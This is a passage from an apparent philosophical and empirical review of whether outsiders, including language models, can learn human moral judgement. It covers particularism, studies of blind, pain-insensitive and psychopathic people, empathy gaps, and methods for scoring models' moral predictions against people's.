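Jonathan Dancy's particularism makes the outsider's task look harder still. Particularists hold that no finite set of principles fixes which features matter morally, or how much, in every case. Dancy adds that any feature can count for an act in one context and against it in another. *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism* calls this claim revolutionary, since even Kant kept duty as a guide to judgement when he dropped happiness.

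Enjoyment, for example, can count for or against an act. If guests are enjoying a noisy party, that is a reason to let it go on. But if a customer enjoys humiliating a waiter, his enjoyment makes his behaviour worse, rather than being a small point in his favour that the waiter's distress outweighs.

Many apparent reversals can be explained as one consideration outweighing another. Breaking a promise to save a life may be right, even though the promise still counts against it. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, describes this using a distinction between total and contributory standards. As a total standard, "killing is wrong" means that every killing is wrong, while as a contributory standard it means only that killing always counts against an act, so self-defence can outweigh it. The enjoyment case is harder to explain with contributory standards because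 enjoyment seems to count in favour of some acts and against others. A defender of principles could say that only innocent enjoyment counts in favour of an act, but deciding which enjoyments are innocent requires a moral judgement.

Not all particularists go as far as Dancy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version accepts that some moral principles may exist but denies that good moral thinking depends on them. On this view, a morally sensitive person would not need principles, and they might lead her into error.

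If Dancy is right, a system that added up a fixed weight for every feature would misjudge the customer. This is only a minor problem for language models, because the effect of one word on a model's prediction depends on the words around it. The more serious problem is that there may be nothing left to learn from examples if every feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another.

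### The argument from finite examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) take up this question in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They start from how descriptive information changes people's moral verdicts. For example, we hear that somebody broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and think it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict.

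Their argument against particularism is based on how people learn to make moral judgements. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts "cruel" or "wrong". She then applies the words to new acts, and mostly agrees with other people. If the acts had no descriptive features in common, her success would be inexplicable. So there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it, and a pattern can in principle be learned.

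Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two situations alike in every descriptive respect deserve the same moral verdict. So we can imagine a table that lists every possible situation with its verdict. McDowell accepts this, but points out that the verdicts might still follow no pattern that anyone could describe in neutral terms. If situations differed in only 30 features, each either present or absent, the table would have 2³⁰ rows, more than a billion. If the verdicts followed no pattern at all, a child who had seen a thousand rows would know nothing about the others. Children evidently learn to judge new situations from far fewer than a billion examples, so something must make the unseen verdicts predictable.

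McDowell can agree that something connects the cases, but say that it lies in the learners. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 on the board and asks a pupil to continue. Infinitely many rules fit those four numbers, but the pupil writes 10, as nearly everyone would. Väyrynen reports that McDowell thinks that even in such mathematical cases a person cannot grasp the rule independently of the inclinations he acquired when he was taught it. A child may likewise extend what she learned about a kicked dog to a forgotten classmate because both upset her in a similar way, although the events look nothing alike. A creature with different responses might have the same lessons and judge new cases differently. Dancy also rejected the inference from learning by examples to general principles, in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*,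 concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling argument against particularism.

Shared responses would explain how children learn even if the acts themselves have no neutral pattern, but it is less clear that they would keep an outsider from learning. Human responses are regular enough for people to agree on most cases, and people have written a great deal about them. A system that could predict what upsets people, and when they blame someone for it, could apply "cruel" correctly without ever being upset itself. McDowell might answer that nobody could make those predictions without understanding what people care about. But an outsider could perhaps gain that understanding from reading, without having human responses of its own.

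Väyrynen raises a different difficulty for McDowell, which is that moral words aren't the only ones that resist definition. Nobody has defined "horse" or "red" in independent terms either, and "painful" may be both indefinable and non-evaluative. The lack of a definition can't be what stops an outsider from learning a word, since computers learned to recognise horses in photographs without one. Väyrynen also separates the claim that cruel acts have no neutral pattern from the claim that their pattern is too complex for language or thought. McDowell makes only the first claim, but if either were true, we would expect to fail to define cruelty.

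Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a principle surveyable if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle that filled 1,000 volumes of an encyclopaedia would be useless to a person who wanted to justify a decision. But Guarini calculates that one version of the Debian operating system, at over 200 million lines of code, would fill about that many volumes, and computers can run it. Morality might therefore have a pattern that no human could state but a large network could learn.

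### Early neural networks

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how somebody could learn right from wrong without moral principles. A network learns from examples, and nobody has to give it a rule about killing or promises.

Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, argues in *Rules* that people judge a situation by matching it to a prototype, a typical case that the brain has built up from earlier experience. His example is an eight-year-old who sees Johnny take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. She recognises a theft at once and tells Johnny off, without consulting a rule about property. The match can be wrong, because Michael may have stolen the banana earlier and Johnny may be taking it back. As she learns more, a better prototype may replace the first one, and she realises that she has misunderstood.

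Churchland's most striking evidence comes from his relative Aunt Betty. A stroke left her unable to produce or understand language in any form, yet she could still comfort a crying child and divide the pastries fairly at lunch. Because she could no longer understand a moral rule, her case is good evidence that moral skill does not consist in consulting stated rules, although it rests on one family's memory of one woman. It also gives some reason to doubt that language models could learn moral skill, because she kept hers without language, and she had spent a lifetime among other people, which a model has not. Churchland compares moral skill to basketball, which nobody learns by memorising instructions. But models learn mainly from examples too, and his account doesn't settle whether written examples are enough.

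Guarini trained a neural network on moral cases, which Churchland had not done. His Moral Case Classifier is tiny by today's standards, with 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 more for working memory, and one output unit. It classifies cases in which one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. The rest of its vocabulary is six motives and eight consequences. Guarini fed in each case one phrase at a time and trained the network to output 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Training worked far better when the network had to output a judgement as each phrase came in than when it output one only for the complete case.

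Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. Four of the training cases involved killing to escape an imposed burden, and four involved allowing someone to die for the same reason. These imitate the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's comparison between ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape and unplugging oneself from a sick violinist whom kidnappers have attached to one's kidneys. Guarini trained the network to classify the killings as impermissible and the cases of allowing someone to die as permissible. It then classified all 33 test cases of each kind the same way.

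He also examined how the network represented the cases internally. The 24 hidden units give each case a position in a 24-dimensional space, and cases with the same verdict ended up near one another, although the network's training did not specify which cases were alike. Killing moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and escaping a burden moved it towards the permissible side. One case of killing to escape a burden was an exception. The network classified it as impermissible, but it lay closer to the permissible cases by a measure of distance that allows for the shape of each group. Guarini's explanation is that the burden outweighed the killing in the hidden units and that the last set of connections reversed the balance.

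Guarini concludes that the network relied on something like contributory standards. Each part of "killing to escape a burden" pushed cases in a consistent direction, which would be hard to explain if the network had treated the phrase as an indivisible whole. This counts against an extreme form of holism, on which the features of a case make no separate contributions to the verdict. It counts less against Dancy, whose holism about reasons Guarini describes as moderate. Guarini still calls Dancy a thoroughgoing particularist, because Dancy rejects moral standards of every kind. Guarini also accepts that context can change how much a feature matters. Detailed planning makes a killing worse in a bank robbery, but in a just war it may make killing less bad by keeping it under control.

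Guarini's experiment shows that a network can extend a set of moral verdicts to new combinations of familiar phrases without anyone giving it a moral rule. But it is a poor test of McDowell's argument, because Guarini chose which verdicts were correct, and the descriptions already picked out what matters morally, with phrases about self-defence and suffering innocents. An outsider given cases in those terms doesn't have to identify what matters, which is the hardest part. A language model has to do that from a whole story, which may include irrelevant details such as the weather or the colour of a car.

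### The theory of appropriateness

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, applies the idea of learned patterns to people as well as machines. It proposes treating people as if each had a language model in the brain. On this theory, a person decides what to do by completing a pattern, as though answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? For example, a man at his cousin's funeral can behave appropriately, wearing a dark suit and keeping his voice down, without feeling grief.

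Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which nobody can state precisely even though people agree on examples. For instance, everyone notices when a stranger stands too close, but there is no agreed distance. They think following such norms usually requires no insight into other minds, because representing the norm itself is enough. This is almost the opposite of McDowell's position. They make an exception for situations that are unfamiliar, complicated and important, where working out what others think may help. They make another for family and friends, where one has to represent the particular people and their relationships with one another. The case of the brother's tuition bill falls under these exceptions.

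The theory fits one change in AI particularly well. In 2016, AI safety researchers used the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put phones aside, because a phone probably belongs to someone. They expected such common sense to be difficult to specify. Leibo and colleagues point out that today's language models already treat phones as more likely than wrappers to belong to someone, although nobody wrote this down for them as a rule.

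However, the theory explains customs like funeral dress more convincingly than it explains why cruelty is wrong. Leibo and colleagues define a norm by what people generally approve and disapprove of, so an observer who can predict approval has learned all of it. They don't equate appropriate with morally good, since whole societies once considered slavery appropriate. In a talk on the theory, Leibo (2025) observed that people find it hard to tell which parts of their own morality are peculiar to their culture, like the colours one wears to a funeral, and which have a deeper reason. If cruelty is wrong for a deeper reason, someone could learn to predict when people will disapprove of it without learning that reason.

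### What would success on new cases refute?

One test is whether a language model can predict people's moral judgements as well as another member of the community could, across hundreds of cases that don't appear in its training text. For example, a woman's sister has had a stroke and speaks slowly. At dinner the woman finishes her sister's sentences, always correctly, and the guests are grateful. Is this kind? The description contains no word like "humiliating" or "considerate" that would reveal the answer. Researchers have to write new vignettes or reword old ones, because a model might have memorized the answers to familiar ones.

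A model that could tell how people will apply "kind" to new cases would refute the claim that this requires having lived a human life or sharing human responses. It would not necessarily refute McDowell. If the model found a neutral pattern in kind acts, he was wrong about kindness. But if it worked out from people's explanations what they care about, it was not the outsider he had in mind. One could distinguish these possibilities by training a model on neutral descriptions of acts with bare labels and no explanations. Even if that model succeeded, McDowell's claim could still hold for "cruel" or "courageous", because he needs only one important moral concept that such an outsider could not learn.

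A network that judged well without any principle people could state would support Dancy's suggestion about how we learn. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that its connections contain the pattern they predicted, so its success would not decide between Dancy and his critics. Failure would be less informative than success, since the model might only have needed more or better examples.

Predicting when people will use the word "kind" is also different from being kind. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argues that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require, and acts kindly because the situation requires it. If a model avoids finishing people's sentences because people would disapprove, that is a different reason from the kind person's, and on Véliz's view a being without feelings could not act for the kind person's reason at all.

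McDowell's outsider has to predict what insiders say, but Väyrynen notes that insiders can be wrong about what their own words apply to. For example, a model that perfectly learned how a Victorian headmaster used "cruel" would classify caning a boy for bad spelling as not cruel.

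## What do people get right about experiences they have never had?

Some people have never seen colour, and a few have never felt physical pain. Researchers have compared their judgements about colour and pain with other people's. The results help test the argument from Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, which predicts that someone who has never had an experience will misjudge how much it matters. They also suggest what mistakes to expect from a judge who knows an experience only from what others say about it.

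### Colour and shape without sight

Blind people understand more about colour than John Locke expected, according to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019). Locke thought that a man born blind could learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but might suppose that "yellow" referred to how they feel. But a blind four-year-old called Kelli knew that only the eyes can perceive colour, and blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue.

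Kim and colleagues studied how blind people learn what things look like. They tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults, 20 in person and 35 online, on the appearance of common animals. In one task, the blind group and the in-person sighted group sorted 30 cards labelled with animals' names, first by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers counted how many people in each group put each pair of animals together, then correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

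Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers, but not what colour they are. If blind people had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best, because it is the easiest to describe. Sighted participants needed only a word or two to label a colour group, such as "black and white", but their labels for shape groups were long and vague.

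Inferring an animal's appearance from its kind fails when the animal is unlike others of that kind. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said the same of elephants, presumably because most land mammals do. But inference is sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish usually do, while most sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

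A judge who has never been bereaved might infer that losing a father is worse than losing a dog. That is generally true, but she could then misjudge the grief of a woman whose father left when she was two and whose dog had slept on her bed for fifteen years.

Another possibility is that people rarely mention the colours of animals. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in a reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, that the way sighted people talk gives blind people little help with animal colours. Speakers seldom have reason to tell a sighted person that crows are black. People who write about grief may also leave out what they expect readers to know already, and a language model would then have to infer it.

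Blind people may also know a fact about colour without using it much. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. This resembles the claim that a judge could know that grief is terrible and still give it too little weight. Unlike a judge who ignores grief, though, a blind person who sorts fruit by taste isn't making a mistake.

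A later experiment makes the blind participants' difficulty with colour look less serious. According to Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, it found that blind people work out the colours of new objects from the objects' category, much as sighted people do. So they seem to understand how colour works and mostly lack information about particular animals, which somebody could tell them.

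### Judging pain without having felt it

Pain matters more to moral judgement than colour does. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, studied people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition. According to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post about the experiment, none of the twelve patients showed any discomfort when researchers pricked or pinched them or applied heat of 50 degrees Celsius.

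The patients and a larger comparison group rated how painful various events would be for someone, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged pain from people's faces and from videos of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which viewers could not see the victim's face or hear a cry. The patients rated the described events much as the comparison group did, and they were about as ready to see pain in a face. But they gave the accidents in the videos significantly lower pain ratings, which also varied more from patient to patient, and they found the videos less upsetting.

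The patients' ratings were closely related to their scores on a questionnaire about emotional empathy, while the comparison group's were not. Danziger and colleagues concluded that someone who has never felt pain may greatly underestimate it in others when emotional cues are missing, unless they have enough empathy to make up for it. In a later brain-imaging study, which the British Psychological Society described, patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective when they watched painful scenes. This pattern appeared only in the patients, and the researchers thought they might rely on taking the other person's emotional perspective because they can't simulate the physical sensation of pain.

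These patients show that people can judge a kind of suffering without having felt it. They don't refute Véliz, who requires only a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like, because they have presumably been hungry, frightened and sad. They have also had a lifetime to learn which injuries make other people scream, so their good ratings of described events may partly reflect remembered facts. Most people similarly lack some experience that others have had. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, the pain researcher Marco Loggia asked how a man can understand menstrual pain.

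The writer of a vignette has usually put the suffering into words, so a language model reading one is in the situation where Danziger's patients did well. A message that barely mentions the important fact is more like the videos. For example, a woman might ask whether she was wrong to snap at a colleague, and add that it was her fourth day back at work after a miscarriage. A reader who has lost a pregnancy would probably notice the miscarriage first. Danziger's results suggest that someone without such experience could miss its importance here, yet give a normal rating if asked directly how painful a miscarriage is.

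### Psychopathy and moral judgement

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder, have little empathy or guilt. If moral judgement rests on feeling, as sentimentalists hold, they should judge badly. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tested this on 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, 23 other offenders there, and 35 men with no convictions. In a separate stress test, the psychopathic men's cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly, while the other men's did, which suggests that the psychopathic men's emotional responses were weak.

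The men answered "yes" or "no" to 21 dilemmas about whether they would harm someone, usually to save others. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. They concluded that normal emotional processing is not necessary for this kind of moral judgement.

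With only 14 psychopathic men, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Eleven of the dilemmas involved personally harming someone to benefit others. The psychopathic men were on average more willing to do this in eight of them, and in four the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. The men also said what they would do, not what they thought was right. The title of another study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, states that psychopathic traits affect the first but not the second.

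Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants, which makes small differences easier to detect. They found a correlation of 0.16 between psychopathy and greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save several in moral dilemmas, and of 0.10 between psychopathy and less advanced moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and about 1 per cent of the variation in reasoning. Greater willingness to sacrifice one person need not be a mistake either, since many utilitarians would recommend it.

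Another test measures whether people can distinguish moral rules from conventions. Hitting a waiter breaks a moral rule, while wearing pyjamas to the restaurant only breaks a convention. Earlier studies had found that psychopaths do poorly at this. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave a version of the test to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners how many of the acts belonged in each category, so that nobody could make a good impression by calling everything immoral. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did.

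In *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy objects that telling the prisoners that exactly half of the acts were moral violations made the test easier. He also points out that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, which doesn't surprise him, because an intelligent person can pick up patterns in how other people use moral words. And prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy scale did do worse. If Levy is right, a high score on this test is weak evidence of moral understanding in a language model, because models are very good at picking up patterns in word use.

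Other experiments suggest that psychopathic traits particularly affect judgements about causing fear. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, point out that most tests ask about killing or injury, which anyone can learn are forbidden. In the first of their three studies, 40 people from a university and its surroundings rated how acceptable it is to make various statements, including threats such as "You better watch your back". People with more psychopathic traits found the frightening statements more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.35. Those traits were not significantly related to their views about physical harm, as measured by a different questionnaire. Cardinale and Marsh then wrote dilemmas that varied fear and injury separately, and they report the same pattern across the three studies, although the samples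 were small.

One psychopathic sex offender could not understand why his victims' fear mattered, saying, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." He recognised their fear but gave it almost no weight, because he judged it by what fear was like for him. *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?* mentions a similar result by Young and colleagues, in which psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm more permissible than other offenders did, perhaps because the victim's suffering moved them less.

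This is the best evidence from psychology that people who lack an ordinary feeling will misjudge cases that depend on it, even if they do well on moral tests in general. But it doesn't show that they can't predict what others would say. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which some participants judged whether an action was acceptable to them and others judged whether society would accept it. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. So their judgements don't seem to differ only because of their feelings.

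### Does having been through it help?

Lived experience of suffering may not make people better judges of others who are suffering in the same way. One possible reason is that people tend to underestimate how powerful an emotional state is when they are not in it themselves, which psychologists call an empathy gap. Loran Nordgren, a psychologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, studies this gap.

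Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five experiments by Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald. They used a computer game in which participants throw a ball to two other players, whom the computer secretly controls. Some participants got a third of the throws and others only a tenth. Those who had just been left out rated missing a party invitation or being turned down for a date as more unpleasant than the others did, but they did not give higher ratings to experiences of fear, anger or disappointment. In another experiment, onlookers underestimated how much an excluded player minded if they believed she was on a different team, but not if they believed she was on theirs.

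A week later, the excluded players also remembered their mood after the game as significantly better than they had reported at the time. In the last experiment, middle-school teachers played the game and then read about a boy who bullied a girl. Teachers who had just been left out of the game thought that the girl suffered more and should get more support, and that the boy deserved a harsher punishment.

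Nearly all of these teachers must have been left out of something before, probably many times. Yet a few minutes of exclusion in a trivial game changed their judgement, which suggests that their earlier experience was not fully informing it. The change may not have been an improvement in every respect, because a teacher who is still hurt by the game may understand Anna better but be too hard on Roger.

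Having coped with a hardship can even make people less sympathetic to someone who fails to cope with it. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, asked 54 people who had signed up to jump into icy water at a "polar plunge" near Chicago to read about Pat, who was determined to take the plunge but gave up because he couldn't stand the cold. Some read the story before their own plunge and others up to a week after it. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat and more contempt. In other studies, Ruttan and colleagues found that people who had endured other distressing events, such as bullying, were also harsher on someone who failed to cope with something similar.

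Ruttan and colleagues suggest that people forget how bad the experience felt but remember that they got through it, so it seems easier in hindsight. They ran another experiment, with a tiring exam, to rule out the possibility that people who had plunged simply knew better than the others that the cold is bearable. People in the middle of the exam were more lenient than those who had finished, although both groups knew what it was like. The effect did not extend to judgements of people who managed to endure the hardship, whom experienced people judged more favourably than inexperienced people did. The researchers also accept that having suffered usually makes people more sympathetic, and cite an experiment in which adults who had had acne felt more compassion for a teenager who had it.

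Most people expect the opposite of what Ruttan and colleagues found. In their Quartz article, *The science of empathy*, the researchers describe asking people which teacher would show more compassion to a bullied student, one who had been bullied or one who never had. The great majority chose the teacher who had been bullied.

A language model may pick up the same bias from its training text if much of that text was written by people looking back, even though it has no hardship of its own to forget or to be proud of having coped with. A memoir written twenty years after a divorce probably makes it sound more bearable than a message posted on the night the husband left. A model learns from both, and it is hard to know which influences its advice more.

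### What do language models recover without senses?

In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-4 to measure how much of people's knowledge of concepts a system can learn from language alone, or from language and images. They found that a system can learn largely from language how emotional or striking something is, and how easily people can picture it. The models were noticeably worse at features that depend on the senses or on moving one's body. For example, it is easier to learn from text that a rose is romantic than what it is like to hold one by the stem.

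*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that research in 2025 found the same pattern using two large collections of word ratings, the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. The paper's researchers also took two experiments in which psychologists had asked people to list the properties of a concept, and repeated them with 21 language models. The models' lists connected abstract concepts, which include most moral ones, with senses, feelings and social life in a consistently different way from people's. Yet the researchers found features related to these dimensions inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models. The models may therefore contain information that they don't use as people do, like the blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but did not sort by them.

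The result about emotion is encouraging for models because moral judgement depends more on how upsetting something is than on how it feels to touch. But knowing that "funeral" is a sad word requires much less than judging whether a man's grief excuses him from giving a speech at his sister's wedding. Models' weakness with the body could also matter. They would probably have more trouble judging what nausea or chronic pain may excuse than what jealousy may, unless people's descriptions of illness make up for that weakness.

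### Can the human cases tell us about language models?

The people in these studies each lack one kind of experience but have had most others, which may be why they do so well. Locke thought a blind man could learn a statue's shape from a description, because he has felt shapes with his hands, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues cannot rule out that touch partly explains why their blind participants did better with shape than with colour. The patients who felt no pain had still been tired and afraid, and had grown up with people who flinched. Psychopathic offenders have needed food and money, and most have presumably lost something they wanted to keep. All of these people fit Kind's account, in which imagination builds on related experience, but on that account a language model has no experience to build on.

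People who lack one kind of experience still have many others, so their successes are weak evidence that a language model could do the same. The exception is when a model matches what they know, which shows that their other experiences weren't necessary for that knowledge. *The Grounding Gap* cites research showing that models can recover part of the structure of colour from text alone, such as which colours resemble one another. Blind adults know this too, so a learner can acquire at least some of what they know about colour without touch, a body or a social life.

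If people with bodies and families underestimate pain in a silent video because they have never felt it, a model with no body might do worse. But a model has learned from far more descriptions of pain than any patient has heard, including accounts by people who hid their pain. Studies of people cannot settle whether that much testimony can make up for so little experience. They also cannot test the strong claim that a judge must have lived some human life, because everyone who takes part in them has lived one.

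## What evidence would show that a system has captured moral judgement?

Researchers can test language models directly, which avoids the problem that every human participant has lived a human life. But a good result can have several explanations. A model that matches the majority's judgement in 95 out of 100 cases may have learned what people care about, or only which words tend to go with blame. The cases and their answers may also have been in its training data. And people who think experience matters for understanding moral judgements, but not for predicting them, would expect the model to do well anyway.

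### Why good answers are not enough

In 2026, May, Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing language models, based on May's distinction between moral performance and moral competence. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain that the roadmap starts from a distinction in Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance is the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. When people perform well, we usually attribute this to their competence. This inference is unsafe with a language model, because the model may have produced the same answer without that competence.

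According to the UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale. Nobody can test a model in advance on every patient who might need a transplant, so a hospital that lets a model help allocate organs needs some reason to expect its next answer to be as good as its earlier ones. May does not believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

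The roadmap by Haas and colleagues describes three difficulties, including the facsimile problem, in which a model may reproduce reasoning from its training data without reasoning about the case. Models have trained on the standard moral puzzles and the commentary about them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions that a model would get wrong if it only reproduced what it had seen. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, a situation few people are likely to have written about.

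They also want researchers to ask each question in several wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", which would not matter to someone thinking about the people in the two cases.

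Another difficulty is that many factors bear on a moral decision and affect one another's importance, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. They propose varying many details in each question, some relevant and some not, to see which change the answer. A story with ten details that can each be present or absent has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

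Moral pluralism is the hardest of the three to address because appropriate answers vary between cultures and areas of life. A question about whether a son may move his mother into a care home might need different answer keys in different countries, and more than one acceptable answer within each. Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing this may take a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Freire and colleagues describe a related problem in the models themselves, which can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, so one good answer is little evidence of which standpoint the next user will get.

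### Four ways to compare a model with people

Most experiments measure prediction, so it matters how they score it. The commonest score is the correlation between a model's ratings and people's mean ratings. Suppose people rate four acts on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good), and the means are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A model exaggerates by multiplying each mean by 1.3, so its ratings are −3.9, −1.3, 1.3 and 3.9. When both lists average zero, as these do, the correlation is

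*r* = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²) = 26 / √(20 × 33.8) = 1,

where *x* stands for people's means and *y* for the model's ratings. A correlation of 1 is perfect, yet every rating is wrong. Correlation also ignores a constant bias. A model that added 2 to each mean would score 1 as well, although it would approve of the second act, which people think is wrong.

High correlations are also easy to get when a test mixes terrible acts with admirable ones. Suppose the mean human ratings of four acts are −3, −2, 2 and 3, and a model gives −2, −3, 3 and 2. The model has ranked both the bad pair and the good pair in the wrong order, but the correlation is still 24/26, or 0.92. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion et al., 2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between people's average judgements and those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on 464 scenarios that ranged from mild misconduct to severe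 harm. That correlation is impressive, but some of it comes from telling very bad acts from good ones.

Absolute error is the average distance between the model's ratings and people's mean ratings. It reflects both exaggeration and constant bias. In the first example, the distances are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, so the average error is 0.6. The two measures can give different results in practice too. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations.

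A low absolute error can also be misleading. If people's mean ratings for a set of disputed cases all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a model that answers 0 every time is never wrong by more than half a point, even though its answers don't depend on the cases at all. A model's error therefore means little unless it is compared with the error from giving the same answer every time.

Both measures compare the model with a mean, which hides disagreement. Suppose five people rate an act 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale, giving a mean of 5.4. A model that always answers 6 is only 0.6 away from the mean, closer than everyone except the person who answered 5, yet it reproduces none of their disagreement. Reporting that the model predicts human judgement better than most humans do would be true on this measure but misleading, because the five people were not trying to guess the average.

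A researcher can detect this by comparing the whole distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of people's answers. One way is to run the model five times, sort its answers and those of five people from lowest to highest, pair them in that order, and average the gaps. Statisticians call this average the Wasserstein distance. If the people answered 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the model that always answers 6 has gaps of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 3, an average of 2.2. A model that answered 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 would have an average gap of 0.4. When the only possible answers are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the researcher just compares the share of each verdict. Russo and colleagues compared shares in this way and found that models matched people on cases where nearly everyone agrees but not on disputed ones.

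Matching the distribution of people's verdicts is a good aim for a predictor but an odd one for an adviser. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) treats it as a fault if a model gives opposite verdicts in indistinguishable runs. A model that reproduced an even split by answering at random would rightly fail this test, because the five people disagree for reasons and each might give the same answer tomorrow. It would be better to ask the model for both an estimate of how opinion divides and its own verdict.

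The remaining measure compares how far people's judgements and the model's move when a researcher alters one detail of a case. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gives the example of a law-abiding person who would not smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for her own child. Suppose 20 per cent of people would smuggle it for the stranger and 60 per cent for the child, a shift of 40 percentage points. One model chooses smuggling 20 per cent of the time in both versions. Another chooses it 35 per cent of the time for the stranger and 75 per cent for the child. The first model matches people exactly in the stranger version but does not respond to the change in relationship. The second is too lenient in both versions, but it gives the relationship the same weight as people do, since its answers also shift by 40 points.

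Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on dilemmas with such changes, and found that models that agreed with people about the original version did not necessarily shift as people did. The comparison used only 132 participants and 20 dilemmas. If the participants were split evenly among the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 judged each version. The measured shift for a single dilemma would then typically be off by about 12 percentage points by chance, while the average shifts in the survey were only 8 to 12 points. The researchers also compared people's shifts with the models' by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the shifts, so a model whose shifts were all three times too large would score as well as one that matched people exactly.

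None of these measures separates a good predictor from a good judge when people judge badly. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which morally irrelevant circumstances changed people's moral judgements, and reports similar effects in models. A competent judge would resist these effects and score lower because its answers would differ from people's.

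### Why researchers need new cases

Test questions often end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of the 100 questions in a test and answers 60 per cent of unfamiliar questions correctly. It will score 40 + 36 = 76, which overstates its accuracy on new questions by 16 points.

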